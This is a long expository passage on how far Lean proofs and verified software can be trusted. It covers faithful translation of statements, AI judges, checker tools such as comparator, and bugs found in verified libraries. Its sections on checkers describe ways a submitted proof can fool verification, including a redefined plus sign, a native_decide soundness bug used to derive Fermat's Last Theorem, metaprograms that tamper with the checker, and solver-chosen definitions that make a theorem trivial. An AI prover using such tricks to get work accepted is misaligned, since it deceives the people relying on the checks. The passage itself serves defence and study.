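Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for k ≥ 9, no algorithm can decide for every e whether n_e exists, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input). The proof uses earlier work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which gives, for any program, a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. If p_e is that polynomial, n_e exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Logicians already knew that deciding this is strictly harder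 than the halting problem. With more complicated definitions, Bastounis and colleagues construct harder and harder versions of the problem, without limit, and they describe faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem".

Lean doesn't catch a careless translation here. Its function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so n_e does not exist. A translation that uses Lean's function sets n_e to 0 and r_e to 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

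The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong about whether the objects in a text exist. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how often the hard cases occur, and authors usually show that an object exists before they use it. Similarly, no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements have proofs, yet AI systems have proved hard theorems. The same limit applies to people if a computer could imitate their reasoning.

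The theorem also does not rule out a translator that sometimes declines to answer. A translator can also avoid the problem in the example by writing the assumption into the statement, as in "if n_e exists, then (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1". It can do this for every e without deciding whether n_e exists. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably say that this changes the text, since the author took n_e to exist. The conditional statement still accurately records what the algebra establishes, and it shows the reader what remains to be proved. The theorem is therefore a good reason to make hidden assumptions explicit, but we can infer little from it about the error rate on ordinary mathematics.

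### Checking that a statement is faithful

Several groups have measured how well methods of checking statements work, but they used different material, so the rows of this table are not directly comparable.

| Method | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 100 reviewed statements (*Formal Conjectures*) | At least 14 were unfaithful |
| AI judge reading both texts | 552 judgements by GPT-5.2 (Ammanamanchi and colleagues) | Caught 91% of errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct |
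| AI agent attempting equivalence proofs and program-correctness proofs | CLEVER, with GPT-5.4 (Sosso and colleagues) | Flagged 76 of 81 flawed tasks and 8 of 80 sound ones |
| The same | CLEVER, with Kimi K2.5 | Flagged 62 of 81 flawed tasks and 1 of 80 sound ones |
| Completed equivalence proof | 77 sound CLEVER tasks for which Claude wrote a valid specification | Accepted 61 |
| Random testing | All 161 CLEVER tasks | Flagged 18 |

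People judge all the other methods against human reading, which is clearly fallible. People wrote the CLEVER references, and half of those were wrong. Reading works best when the statement is short and the reader knows both Lean and the subject, but few people know both.

A counterexample proves that a statement is false. The big audit found 79 counterexamples among its 10,318 problems. Searching for counterexamples misses statements that are true but too weak. Checking for contradictory hypotheses can catch the vacuous ones. For other weak statements, a suspiciously easy proof is sometimes the only warning.

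Random testing is related to counterexample search but takes less effort. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier test of this kind flagged 18 tasks in CLEVER, mostly ones whose specifications constrained the output too little. Random testing can therefore catch some weak specifications, but that test missed most of the flawed ones.

Proving two independent formalizations equivalent can catch errors, since two people or systems are unlikely to make the same slip, but it also rejects many good specifications. For 16 of the 77 tasks in the table, Claude wrote a valid specification but could not prove it equivalent to a sound reference, mostly because the two followed different readings of the description. Asking Claude for several readings of each description barely helped.

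The method can also accept bad ones. Sometimes both specifications contain the same error. CLEVER's test also has a loophole, because it asks for a proof that, for every program f,

f satisfies P on all inputs ⟺ f satisfies Q on all inputs

If no program can satisfy either P or Q, both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, so it holds even if P and Q have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring P and Q to agree on each input separately, or asking for a program that satisfies each specification.

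Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 raised about three false alarms for every correct one, while nine out of ten of GPT-5.4's alarms were correct. GPT-5.4 is the newer model, but the tasks also differed. GPT-5.2 read an informal problem and a Lean statement and judged whether a particular type of error was present. By my estimate from the published figures, the error was present in only about 15% of cases, so any alarm in the other roughly 85% was false. GPT-5.4 had a second formal specification to compare, could use Lean, and had to support each complaint with an argument or a counterexample. Half of its tasks were flawed. Its success rate may also be overstated, because Sosso and colleagues measured it against flaws that Claude had found, so missing a flaw that Claude had also overlooked would not count against it.

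AI judges have also failed badly in practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. According to its paper, 56% of the target statements in one of the books were now in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues report that Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, went through those statements and could not find one without a fatal error, though this is one critic's verdict on one book.

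Back-translation means having an AI system turn the Lean statement back into English so that someone can compare it with the original claim. It helps people who can't read Lean. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone then has to check the back-translation too, which is the same problem in the other direction, but they give no measurements. One risk is that the AI system will write what the Lean statement was obviously supposed to mean instead of what it does mean, for example by describing subtraction that stops at zero as ordinary subtraction.

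Another precaution is to agree on the statement before anyone has a proof. AI-assisted work produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, and then a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. People confirmed both results by checking formal proofs against statements already in Google DeepMind's collection. Nobody could have adjusted those statements to suit the proofs, and other people and AI systems had had a chance to find mistakes in them.

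Even an agreed statement can allow unintended answers if it leaves the type of the answer open. Suppose a problem asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 and leaves a blank for the answer. Lean infers the type of the numbers from whatever fills the blank. The rational number 1 is then correct, but so is the natural number 0, because 1/2 rounds down to 0 in the natural numbers. The collection therefore now fixes the type of the answer in advance.

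## The software around the checker and the program that finally runs

Agreeing on a statement in advance only helps if the software checks the proof against that statement. A proof passes through an elaborator, a build tool, stored files and a display program before anyone sees the word "verified", and each can mislead a user even when the kernel works correctly.

Lean's manual recommends different checks depending on how far the user trusts the proof's author. An honest author may make mistakes or use buggy tactics, but only a malicious one tries to get round the system. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

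### Four checks and a redefined plus sign

| Check | What it newly rules out | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful build, or blue ticks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem, honest bugs in tactics | Missing proofs in earlier lemmas, false axioms |
| Axiom list | Those missing proofs, and custom axioms | A declaration that never went through the kernel |
| Replay with lean4checker | Simple ways of bypassing the kernel | A statement that doesn't mean what it seems to, a maliciously malformed file |
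| Comparison with comparator | Altered statements, malicious code | A mistake in the user's own statement, a hole in the sandbox, a bug in every kernel used |

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line file that passes the first three checks:

`local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := Nat.mul`

`theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl`

The first line makes + mean multiplication for natural numbers, so the theorem states that 1 × 0 = 0. This is true, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The build succeeds, the axiom list contains nothing unexpected, and replaying the proof produces no errors. But if the user prints the theorem, Lean displays it as 1 + 0 = 0.

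The replay tool, lean4checker, reads the files in which Lean stores accepted declarations and sends each declaration through the kernel again. This catches a metaprogram that wrote a theorem into Lean's records without a kernel check. But the tool doesn't check whether the file contains the theorem the user wanted. Carneiro remarked in the same discussion that an empty file could pass such a check.

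Comparator gets the missing information from the user, who writes the statement. The user's file, called the challenge, contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party's file, called the solution, must contain the same theorem with a proof. Comparator checks that the statement and every definition behind it are identical in the two files, that the proof uses only the axioms the user permits, and that the chosen kernels accept it. Rute's file fails because `+` means addition in the challenge.

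An earlier tool, SafeVerify, made the same comparison. A Lean user called GasStationManager wrote it for single-file submissions, and it trusted whatever the file imported. Carneiro pointed out that a submitter could put malicious code or malformed declarations in a second file and import that file. For larger projects, Rute suggested running lean4checker on everything and using SafeVerify only to compare the statements. Comparator also replays the solution's imports.

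Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, gives the example of a challenge to prove

RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution

where the solver chooses the definition of ChallengeSolution. The user wants to see True or False there. A solver can instead define it as RiemannHypothesis and prove the equivalence in one step, and comparator will accept the result. The proved theorem is true, but it doesn't answer the question. The documentation says that a person or another program must always inspect definitions supplied in this way.

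### Building a proof means running its author's code

While Lean builds a file, the metaprograms in it can do anything that the user's account permits, such as deleting other files. Niels Voss, another contributor to Rute's discussion, warned that a file could alter the Lean installation so that it always accepted certain proofs, perhaps under the guise of a repair. This would have the same effect as Thompson's corrupted compiler, but an attacker would need far less skill.

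The check can be compromised before it begins, even if the user is careful. Comparator's documentation tells users not to compile the solution beforehand on the machine that will check it, because the solution might rewrite the challenge file. Comparator would then correctly report that the proof matches the challenge, but it would be using the altered challenge instead of the user's original.

Comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox, where the build can write to the project's build directory but not to the rest of the user's files. It then exports the proof to a plain data format, and the kernels check that data outside the sandbox without running any of the author's code. The export also avoids a weakness of lean4checker, which loads Lean's stored files into memory without validating their format, so an attacker could craft a file with invalid memory addresses.

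Using the sandbox requires trusting it, along with the operating system and the hardware. The documentation has included an extra command to guard against a known vulnerability in the sandboxing tool. The developers expected Linux 7.1 to fix that vulnerability.

A newer command, `lake check`, makes it easier for people to recheck their own projects. As de Moura describes it, the command exports the project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. The option `--paranoid` adds the four other kernels that ship with Lean, including the two verified ones, and a copy of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator. If a hostile proof corrupts that copy's memory, the program should stop instead of returning a wrong answer. But `lake check` rechecks a project's own statements, so anyone who suspects that a statement has changed still needs comparator.

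### When the proof is a calculation

Some proofs depend on a long calculation that the kernel can do only slowly. So Lean also lets an author compile the calculation into machine code, run it, and record the answer as an axiom. The best-known tactic for this is `native_decide`.

Such a proof adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, along with many hand-written substitutions. To make programs faster, a Lean author can tell the compiler to replace a function with a different one, or with C or C++ code. Lean doesn't require a proof that the replacement gives the same answers. Voss counted hundreds of these substitutions in Lean and thought it very unlikely that all of them were right. `#print axioms` doesn't list them individually.

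Using GPT-5.6, Trail of Bits found a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled code of a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, past the end of the string, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. With the string "a truly marvelous proof", ordinary evaluation proved that the piece was empty, and `native_decide` "proved" that it was the full phrase. Together these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Trail of Bits used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

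Here the proved statement, the equation between the two strings, was false. The kernel made no mistake, because the equation does follow from the false axiom that `native_decide` had added. The trick was visible in the axiom list, which had a fourth entry with `native_decide` in its name. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and a fix for the wrong answer within five days.

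When cmlsharp (2025) reported another bug of this kind in December 2025, Eric Wieser replied that `native_decide` "is well-known to have soundness bugs", though he welcomed further reports. Lean's manual, however, describes compiled calculations inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy. Trusting them seems reasonable for one's own work. For a stranger's proof, the simplest policy is to permit only the three standard axioms, and comparator then rejects every proof that relies on compiled calculations. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has also given each compiled calculation its own axiom instead of using one general axiom for all of them, so a reader can see exactly which unproved results a theorem depends on.

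### Thirteen million lines on 96 cores

All these checks assume that somebody can build the project. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* that its proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Anthropic rechecked the proof with comparator and nanoda, and asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, to look at it.

Buzzard tried to compile the code in a sandbox on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He recounts on Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled. The proof is a little over five times as long as Mathlib, but The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that it took him nearly twenty times as long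 to compile.

Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating by asking an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since an exploit might need another kind of code. The agent flagged roughly 100 of the 13.4 million lines, few enough for one person to read. A clean result from this check would be weaker evidence than one from comparator, because the agent may have missed some lines and a metaprogram could be hidden inside something that looks like a definition.

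Few readers have such a machine, so most have to trust someone else's report that the build succeeded and the kernels agreed. Anyone with the hardware can repeat the check, which is not possible with most expert opinions, but very few people will.

De Moura concedes that the external checkers themselves are the obstacle for larger developments. The most promising solution is to divide the work. Carneiro explained that a whole project is correct if every file passes a replay that assumes its imports are correct. Different machines or people could therefore check different files. They would still have to stop untrusted files from running code when a checker loads them, and protect any stored results they reuse. Bailey, who wrote nanoda, doubted that one procedure would suit everybody. He thought a full replay was worthwhile for a high-profile result but too slow for automatic graders or AI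 training.

### From the proof to the running program

The string-cutting bug matters even to people who never use compiled calculations in proofs. Suppose someone proves that a program ignores any request beyond the end of a string. The proof relies on the function's logical definition, which returns an empty string. But people run the compiled version, which before the fix could return the entire string, so the program could violate the theorem even though the theorem was true in Lean's logic.

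Voss gave a simpler example of the difference. A student has to write a program that takes a number n and returns a prime greater than n, and the program's type guarantees that any result is such a prime. The student can prove by contradiction that such a function exists and then declare a function of the right type that calls itself forever. Lean accepts this function, and the guarantee about its result is true, but the program never returns one. Voss considered verifying what compiled Lean code does orders of magnitude harder than verifying a proof.

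Every verified program depends on some unverified layers like this, and researchers have been finding bugs in them for more than a decade. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and comes with machine-checked proofs that the copies stay consistent. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs:

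| Where | Bugs | Status of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | True, but it assumed something false about the surroundings or did not cover the failure |
| Specification | 2 | True, but weaker than users would expect |
| Verification tools | 3 | In two cases, the tools could report a false theorem as verified |

The shim bugs were ordinary mistakes. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every thousand events, but deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data in the snapshot. Chapar relied on the network delivering each message exactly once, but used a protocol that can duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one.

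In another case, the failure was in a function that Rocq had generated from verified code. The function ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the leading server crashed. The proof established that the function gives the right answer, but not that it has enough memory to finish.

The worst tool bug was in the program that built IronFleet. For each file, it searched the verifier's output for a line giving the number of errors and stopped reading there. If the underlying solver had crashed, that line gave zero errors because the solver had checked nothing, and the verifier reported the crash on a later line. The build tool then reported success for any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The solver always crashed in the IronFleet download because the download combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries. Fonseca and colleagues found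 no sign that this had let an error into IronFleet itself.

The proofs worked as intended. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study, deliberately looking for mistakes in how the three verified prototypes implemented their protocols, and found none. In a sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 such mistakes, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample. Still, all 16 bugs found in the prototypes were in the specification, the shim layer or the auxiliary tools, which typically amount to only a few hundred lines.

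### A verified compression library

The same thing happened in 2026 with lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a Claude agent attacked the library. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent then fed the library randomly altered files, in more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

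One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. Computers usually do such sums with 64-bit numbers, which go back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file gave n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.29.1* (14 April 2026) describes the fix, which makes the program stop with an out-of-memory error.

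Neither bug makes the theorem false, because the theorem concerns data already in memory and both failures occurred while the program was reading a file. The runtime bug is more worrying, because a programmer could have verified every line of their own Lean code and still shipped the bug.

### Flaws in verified cryptography

Cryptographic libraries are among the few verified programs that large numbers of people use. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two of them, libcrux and hpke-rs.

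Nine of the bugs were in code that nobody had verified, so no theorem covered them. In one case, versions of the code for different processors used different byte orders, which caused decryption failures in part of the Signal messaging system. In another, a counter could overflow and restart, so the library could encrypt two messages with the same supposedly unique number, a serious mistake in many encryption schemes.

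The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Three of them are a wrong constant and a missing step in the specification material for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, and what Kobeissi calls a false proof about converting data to bytes. The fourth, which is similar to the string-cutting bug, was in proofs for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. These proofs relied on axioms describing how certain fast processor instructions behave. The description of multiplication was wrong, so results that depended on it had not really been proved.

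Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, disagreed. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he wrote in February that people had so far found no bugs in the verified code. He listed two recent bugs outside it, including one he had introduced himself. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), where it also complained that the makers of libcrux had blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes. Neither side is neutral. They may also be using "bug" differently, since a wrong specification is not a bug in the program. Kobeissi also raised the count from five vulnerabilities to 13 between February and June.

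Bhargavan reports that HACL*, an older library, has had specification errors twice in nine years, and that users have more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C code that accompany it. The verified part is much larger, producing 135,000 lines of C and assembly code.

People who verify programs usually have to leave some code outside the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers security software written by AI agents in the language SPARK, describes how this works for random numbers and network connections. Each gets a wrapper with a written contract. The prover checks that the rest of the program uses the wrapper as the contract requires, but assumes that the wrapper itself does what the contract specifies. If the random-number wrapper returns predictable numbers, the encryption is worthless even though every proof remains valid.

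Even a compiler that works as designed can make cryptographic code insecure. Such code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because an attacker who measures the time could otherwise learn something about the key. Programmers avoid steps whose timing depends on the key, but Bhargavan notes that optimizing compilers sometimes put such steps back to make the program faster. The program still computes the right output, so a theorem about its output is still true. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) states that its theorems don't cover these leaks and that users have to trust the Rust compiler.

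Even before compilation, the prover may be working on a translation of the program rather than the program itself. Libcrux is written in Rust, but many of its proofs are in the language F*, and a tool called hax translates the Rust into F* in 35 phases. In a second paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi argues that some of these phases distort the program's meaning. If so, a theorem proved about the translation may not hold for the Rust code.

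### Proving things about machine code

One way to stop trusting the compiler is to verify its output. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem that does this for open-source libraries. The project compiles each library into a single program for RISC-V processors and combines the machine code with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process. A Claude agent then proves in Rocq that the program never crashes on any input below 64 megabytes. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. Anthropic and Theorem applied the method to 239 test programs from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs in the process, some of which only appear with inputs of tens of megabytes.

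A compiler bug can't invalidate such a proof, because the proof is about the machine code the compiler produced. But most people run these libraries on other kinds of processor, so their machine code is different and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The proof's models of the processor and Linux also have to be accurate.

An accurate model of the processor may still leave out a rule set by the operating system. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that stored values in the processor register x18. In hardware, x18 works like the registers next to it, but Apple's macOS reserves it, so programs must not rely on it. Ordinary testing exposed the mistake, which a correctness proof could easily have missed because the model described the hardware and had no obvious place for such a rule.

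OSS-Verify's theorems also depend on how the test program uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data from a buffer. The library should limit each request to the data that remains, but it mistakenly uses the size of the whole buffer as the limit. The test program opens a buffer of any size, asks once for up to 64 bytes and closes it. This is safe, so the theorem that the test program never crashes is true. But if another program opens a 64-byte buffer and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read starts at byte 40 and goes 16 bytes past the end.

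Lim and colleagues propose replacing these test programs with ones that can make any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that follows the library's rules. They have written such programs for 29 libraries and published them as open challenges because the proofs will be harder. A prover would have to handle call sequences of any length and data that the library keeps between calls.

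## Whether selecting accepted proofs also selects flawed statements

When someone publishes a list of hard theorems as open challenges, as Lim and colleagues did, AI provers will solve some and fail on the rest. Flawed statements will be over-represented among the solved ones, because a statement that is vacuous or too weak is often much easier to prove than the one its author meant. This will happen without any cheating, even if a prover works through the list in order and was never trained on accepted proofs.

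### How large the effect can be

Say that a statement has a loophole if an easier argument settles it without settling the intended question. Let e be the share of statements with a loophole, g the chance that the prover settles such a statement, and t the chance that it settles a sound one. The flawed share among accepted proofs is then

eg / (eg + (1 − e)t)

The figures in this table are invented. They describe two provers that each try the same 1,000 statements, of which 5% have a loophole.

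| | Weak prover (g = 60%, t = 2%) | Strong prover (g = 95%, t = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs of flawed statements | 30 | about 48 |
| Accepted proofs of sound statements | 19 | 285 |
| Flawed share | about 61% | about 14% |

The strong prover gets through more loopholes than the weak one, but it also solves so many more sound problems that flawed statements make up a smaller share of its accepted proofs. The odds that an accepted proof belongs to a flawed statement are the odds for the whole list, e to 1 − e, multiplied by g/t. The ratio g/t is 30 for the weak prover and about 3 for the strong one. If loopholes were no easier than sound problems, it would be 1, and selecting accepted proofs would not change the odds. The effect is therefore largest on problems that a prover can rarely solve without a loophole, such as open conjectures.

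False statements can count as loopholes too. They are fairly harmless when a prover can only submit proofs, because a sound kernel will never accept a proof of one. But most runs on open conjectures also accept disproofs. If a formalizer forgets a hypothesis and the conjecture becomes false for a trivial reason, a short disproof will count as settling it, even though the intended conjecture is still open.

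### Erdős problem 124

On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had solved problem 124 from the Erdős problems website in Lean without human help. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". He also remarked that the proof was very short.

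Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked two versions of it, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of a few given whole numbers d, with no power used twice. Each d is at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) must add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the easier version, 1 counts as a power of each d, so the available powers for 3, 4 and 7 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By Brown's criterion, sums of entries in such a list cover every positive whole number if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the total of the earlier entries by more than 1. For any entry N, the powers of d below N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these bounds over all the d gives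 at least N − 1, so the criterion holds and the easier version is solved. The harder version, which Erdős had published with three coauthors in 1996, excludes the smallest powers, so this argument no longer works.

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis" and that nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem in two fairly obscure problem collections, though he called this speculation.

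The Lean statement, which came from Google DeepMind's collection, also had an error. *Formal Conjectures* reports that it included an unintended extra hypothesis. This did no harm because Aristotle's proof didn't use the hypothesis. Anyone who checked the Lean text against the English would have found this error but missed the important one, which was in the English.

Problem 728, whose original wording also allowed a trivial answer, went through a similar process. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced an Aristotle proof on 4 January 2026, but it was unclear whether the proof settled the version Erdős had meant. After more work with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof on 6 January, and the problem now counts as fully resolved.

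### Counts from larger runs

Several teams have run AI systems on whole collections of open problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes ordinary mathematical prose instead of Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) breaks down the results on Erdős problems of AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that uses Lean. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports the same system's results on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

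| Run | Statements tried | Correct or accepted solutions | Did they answer the intended question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 63 | 13 did, 50 did not |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9, from seven problems | Four problems clearly settled, three only partly or on some readings |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | Human review found no misformalization |

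Aletheia's results look like the weak prover's. Of its 63 correct solutions, 50 (79%) answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Another 137 of its answers were wrong, and graders could not classify 12 more. The formula can also be run backwards to estimate how much easier the problems with a loophole were. If those 50 were the only ones among the 700 problems, Aletheia solved all of them and 2% of the sound problems. If 30% of the 700 had a loophole, Aletheia was still about nine times as likely to solve one of those as a sound problem. Selection would have played no part only if 79% of all 700 had a loophole, which is hard to believe.

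Part of this comes from working in prose. Some of the problems contained errors by Erdős or by the website. More often, Aletheia gave a technical term a legitimate but unintended meaning, because nobody had given it the website's conventions. A Lean statement fixes the meaning before the prover starts, so the prover can't switch to an easier reading, but whoever writes the statement can still choose the wrong one.

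Problem 741 shows how much can depend on that choice. It concerns the "density" of certain sets of whole numbers, roughly the proportion of all whole numbers that a set makes up in the long run. For some sets this proportion never approaches a single value, and mathematicians then distinguish an upper density from a lower one. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for sets whose proportion does approach a single value and proved it for upper density. The claim about lower density is still open, but the website marks the problem as solved. The system also resolved two of the three parts of problem 12 and a variant of problem 138 that Erdős himself had posed, though both problems remain open. These are real results about slightly different questions, so neither "flawed" nor "genuine" describes them well. The nine may also leave out accepted proofs that reviewers had already discarded as misformalized,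 which makes them hard to compare with Aletheia's 63.

The OEIS run showed no sign of this effect. AlphaProof Nexus settled 44 of the 492 conjectures, or 9%. If 5% of the statements had loopholes and the system found 60% of them, like the invented weak prover, about 15 of the 44 accepted solutions would concern flawed statements. Reviewers found none. They may have missed some, but more likely, far fewer than 5% of the statements had loopholes. Adamczewski points out that conjectures about integer sequences mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so there are few definitions to get wrong.

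Adamczewski then gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them for up to $50 each. A second pass with comparator rejected five of the 147 solutions because of an unusual defect in their Lean statements. Nobody rechecked the statements for other errors this time, and Adamczewski thinks that some are probably misformalized and that those are probably easier to settle.

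In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested their system of the same name on 236 open statements from Google DeepMind's collection. The system runs a language model in a loop with Lean until Lean accepts a proof or the money runs out. It settled eight statements, two of them only after the researchers had repaired the statement. They also list ten statements with defects, including those two, and a group in which the solver could edit the answer to make the claim trivial. They don't say for how many of the ten h1 had produced an accepted proof, so these figures don't show what share of its accepted proofs were of flawed statements.

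Some of the defects are easy to see once someone points them out. A problem about the smallest triangle formed by a set of points used a formula in which areas can be negative, and it allowed two corners to be the same point. Another required a single number that worked for every N, although the right answer depends on N. A third was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, that any space with certain properties of a sphere is a sphere. The Lean version covered smooth four-dimensional spaces but omitted the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Without that condition, some spaces meet all the others but are not spheres, and h1 found a short disproof.

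### Easy successes and stubborn failures

People usually discover that a formal statement is flawed when a prover succeeds too easily. The statement may be too weak or, if disproofs count, false for a silly reason. A short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, would make any mathematician suspicious. *Formal Conjectures* reports that when people inspect the results of AlphaProof, DeepMind's Lean prover, they mostly find misformalizations.

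If the prover isn't looking for a disproof, a false statement produces only failure. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, met this while formalizing statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model trained on a sample will do on new data. They planned the proofs, and Claude wrote most of the 30,000 lines of Lean. Three of the target statements were false:

- One bounded how much the number of small balls needed to cover a set can grow when the balls' radius is halved. The hypotheses guaranteed only that the number is finite.
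- Another said that at least one of two conditions always holds, although for some parameter values neither does.
- The third used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. That works if the curve falls steadily from the rectangle's top corner, but this curve could rise.

All three false statements had passed several rounds in which the AI judged its own work. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proof and proposing increasingly drastic reorganisations, but never concluded that the statement was false. People found the errors by constructing counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues call a successful proof of a false statement their most dangerous failure, but in these three cases no proof succeeded, and a sound kernel would not have accepted one. The errors led to wasted work instead. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review each statement before anyone tries to prove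 it, and that repeated failure prompt a second look at the statement.

But repeated failure is often weak evidence. In the same project, the agent failed three times to prove a true result about Gaussian distributions because the instructions left out a necessary trick, and it succeeded once the fourth version included it. How strongly a failure suggests that a statement is false depends on how often the prover fails on true ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of statements are false. If the prover proves 90% of the true ones, a failure raises the chance that the statement is false from 5% to about 34%. If it proves only 2% of them, the chance barely changes, rising to 5.1%. Failure is therefore a useful warning on routine lemmas, but on open conjectures it is success that should raise suspicion.

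Letting the prover submit disproofs reveals some of these failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. This matters a good deal in a system like h1, where the model is instructed never to give up and never to describe a problem as impossible in its notes. One of h1's successful attempts took 95 hours. Without the option of a disproof, it could spend as long on a false statement and leave no sign that the statement was at fault.

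An easy proof doesn't conclusively show that a statement is flawed either. In the thread on problem 124, Buzzard argued that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions, and cited a theorem of logic that some statements have only enormously long proofs. James Hanson replied that the statements in that theorem are artificial, and that nobody can rule out an elementary three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He agreed that problem 124 had probably been miswritten.

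### When search repairs statements

Because people notice suspicious successes, running provers over a collection may be the best way to clean it up. Maintainers can fix each loophole a prover finds. In the invented example, the weak prover's first run finds 30 of the 50 loopholes. If the maintainers repair those and run it again, the share of new accepted proofs whose statements are flawed falls from 61% to about 38%, and after another round to about 20%. Real progress would probably be slower, because the loopholes that remain after one run are likely to be harder to find.

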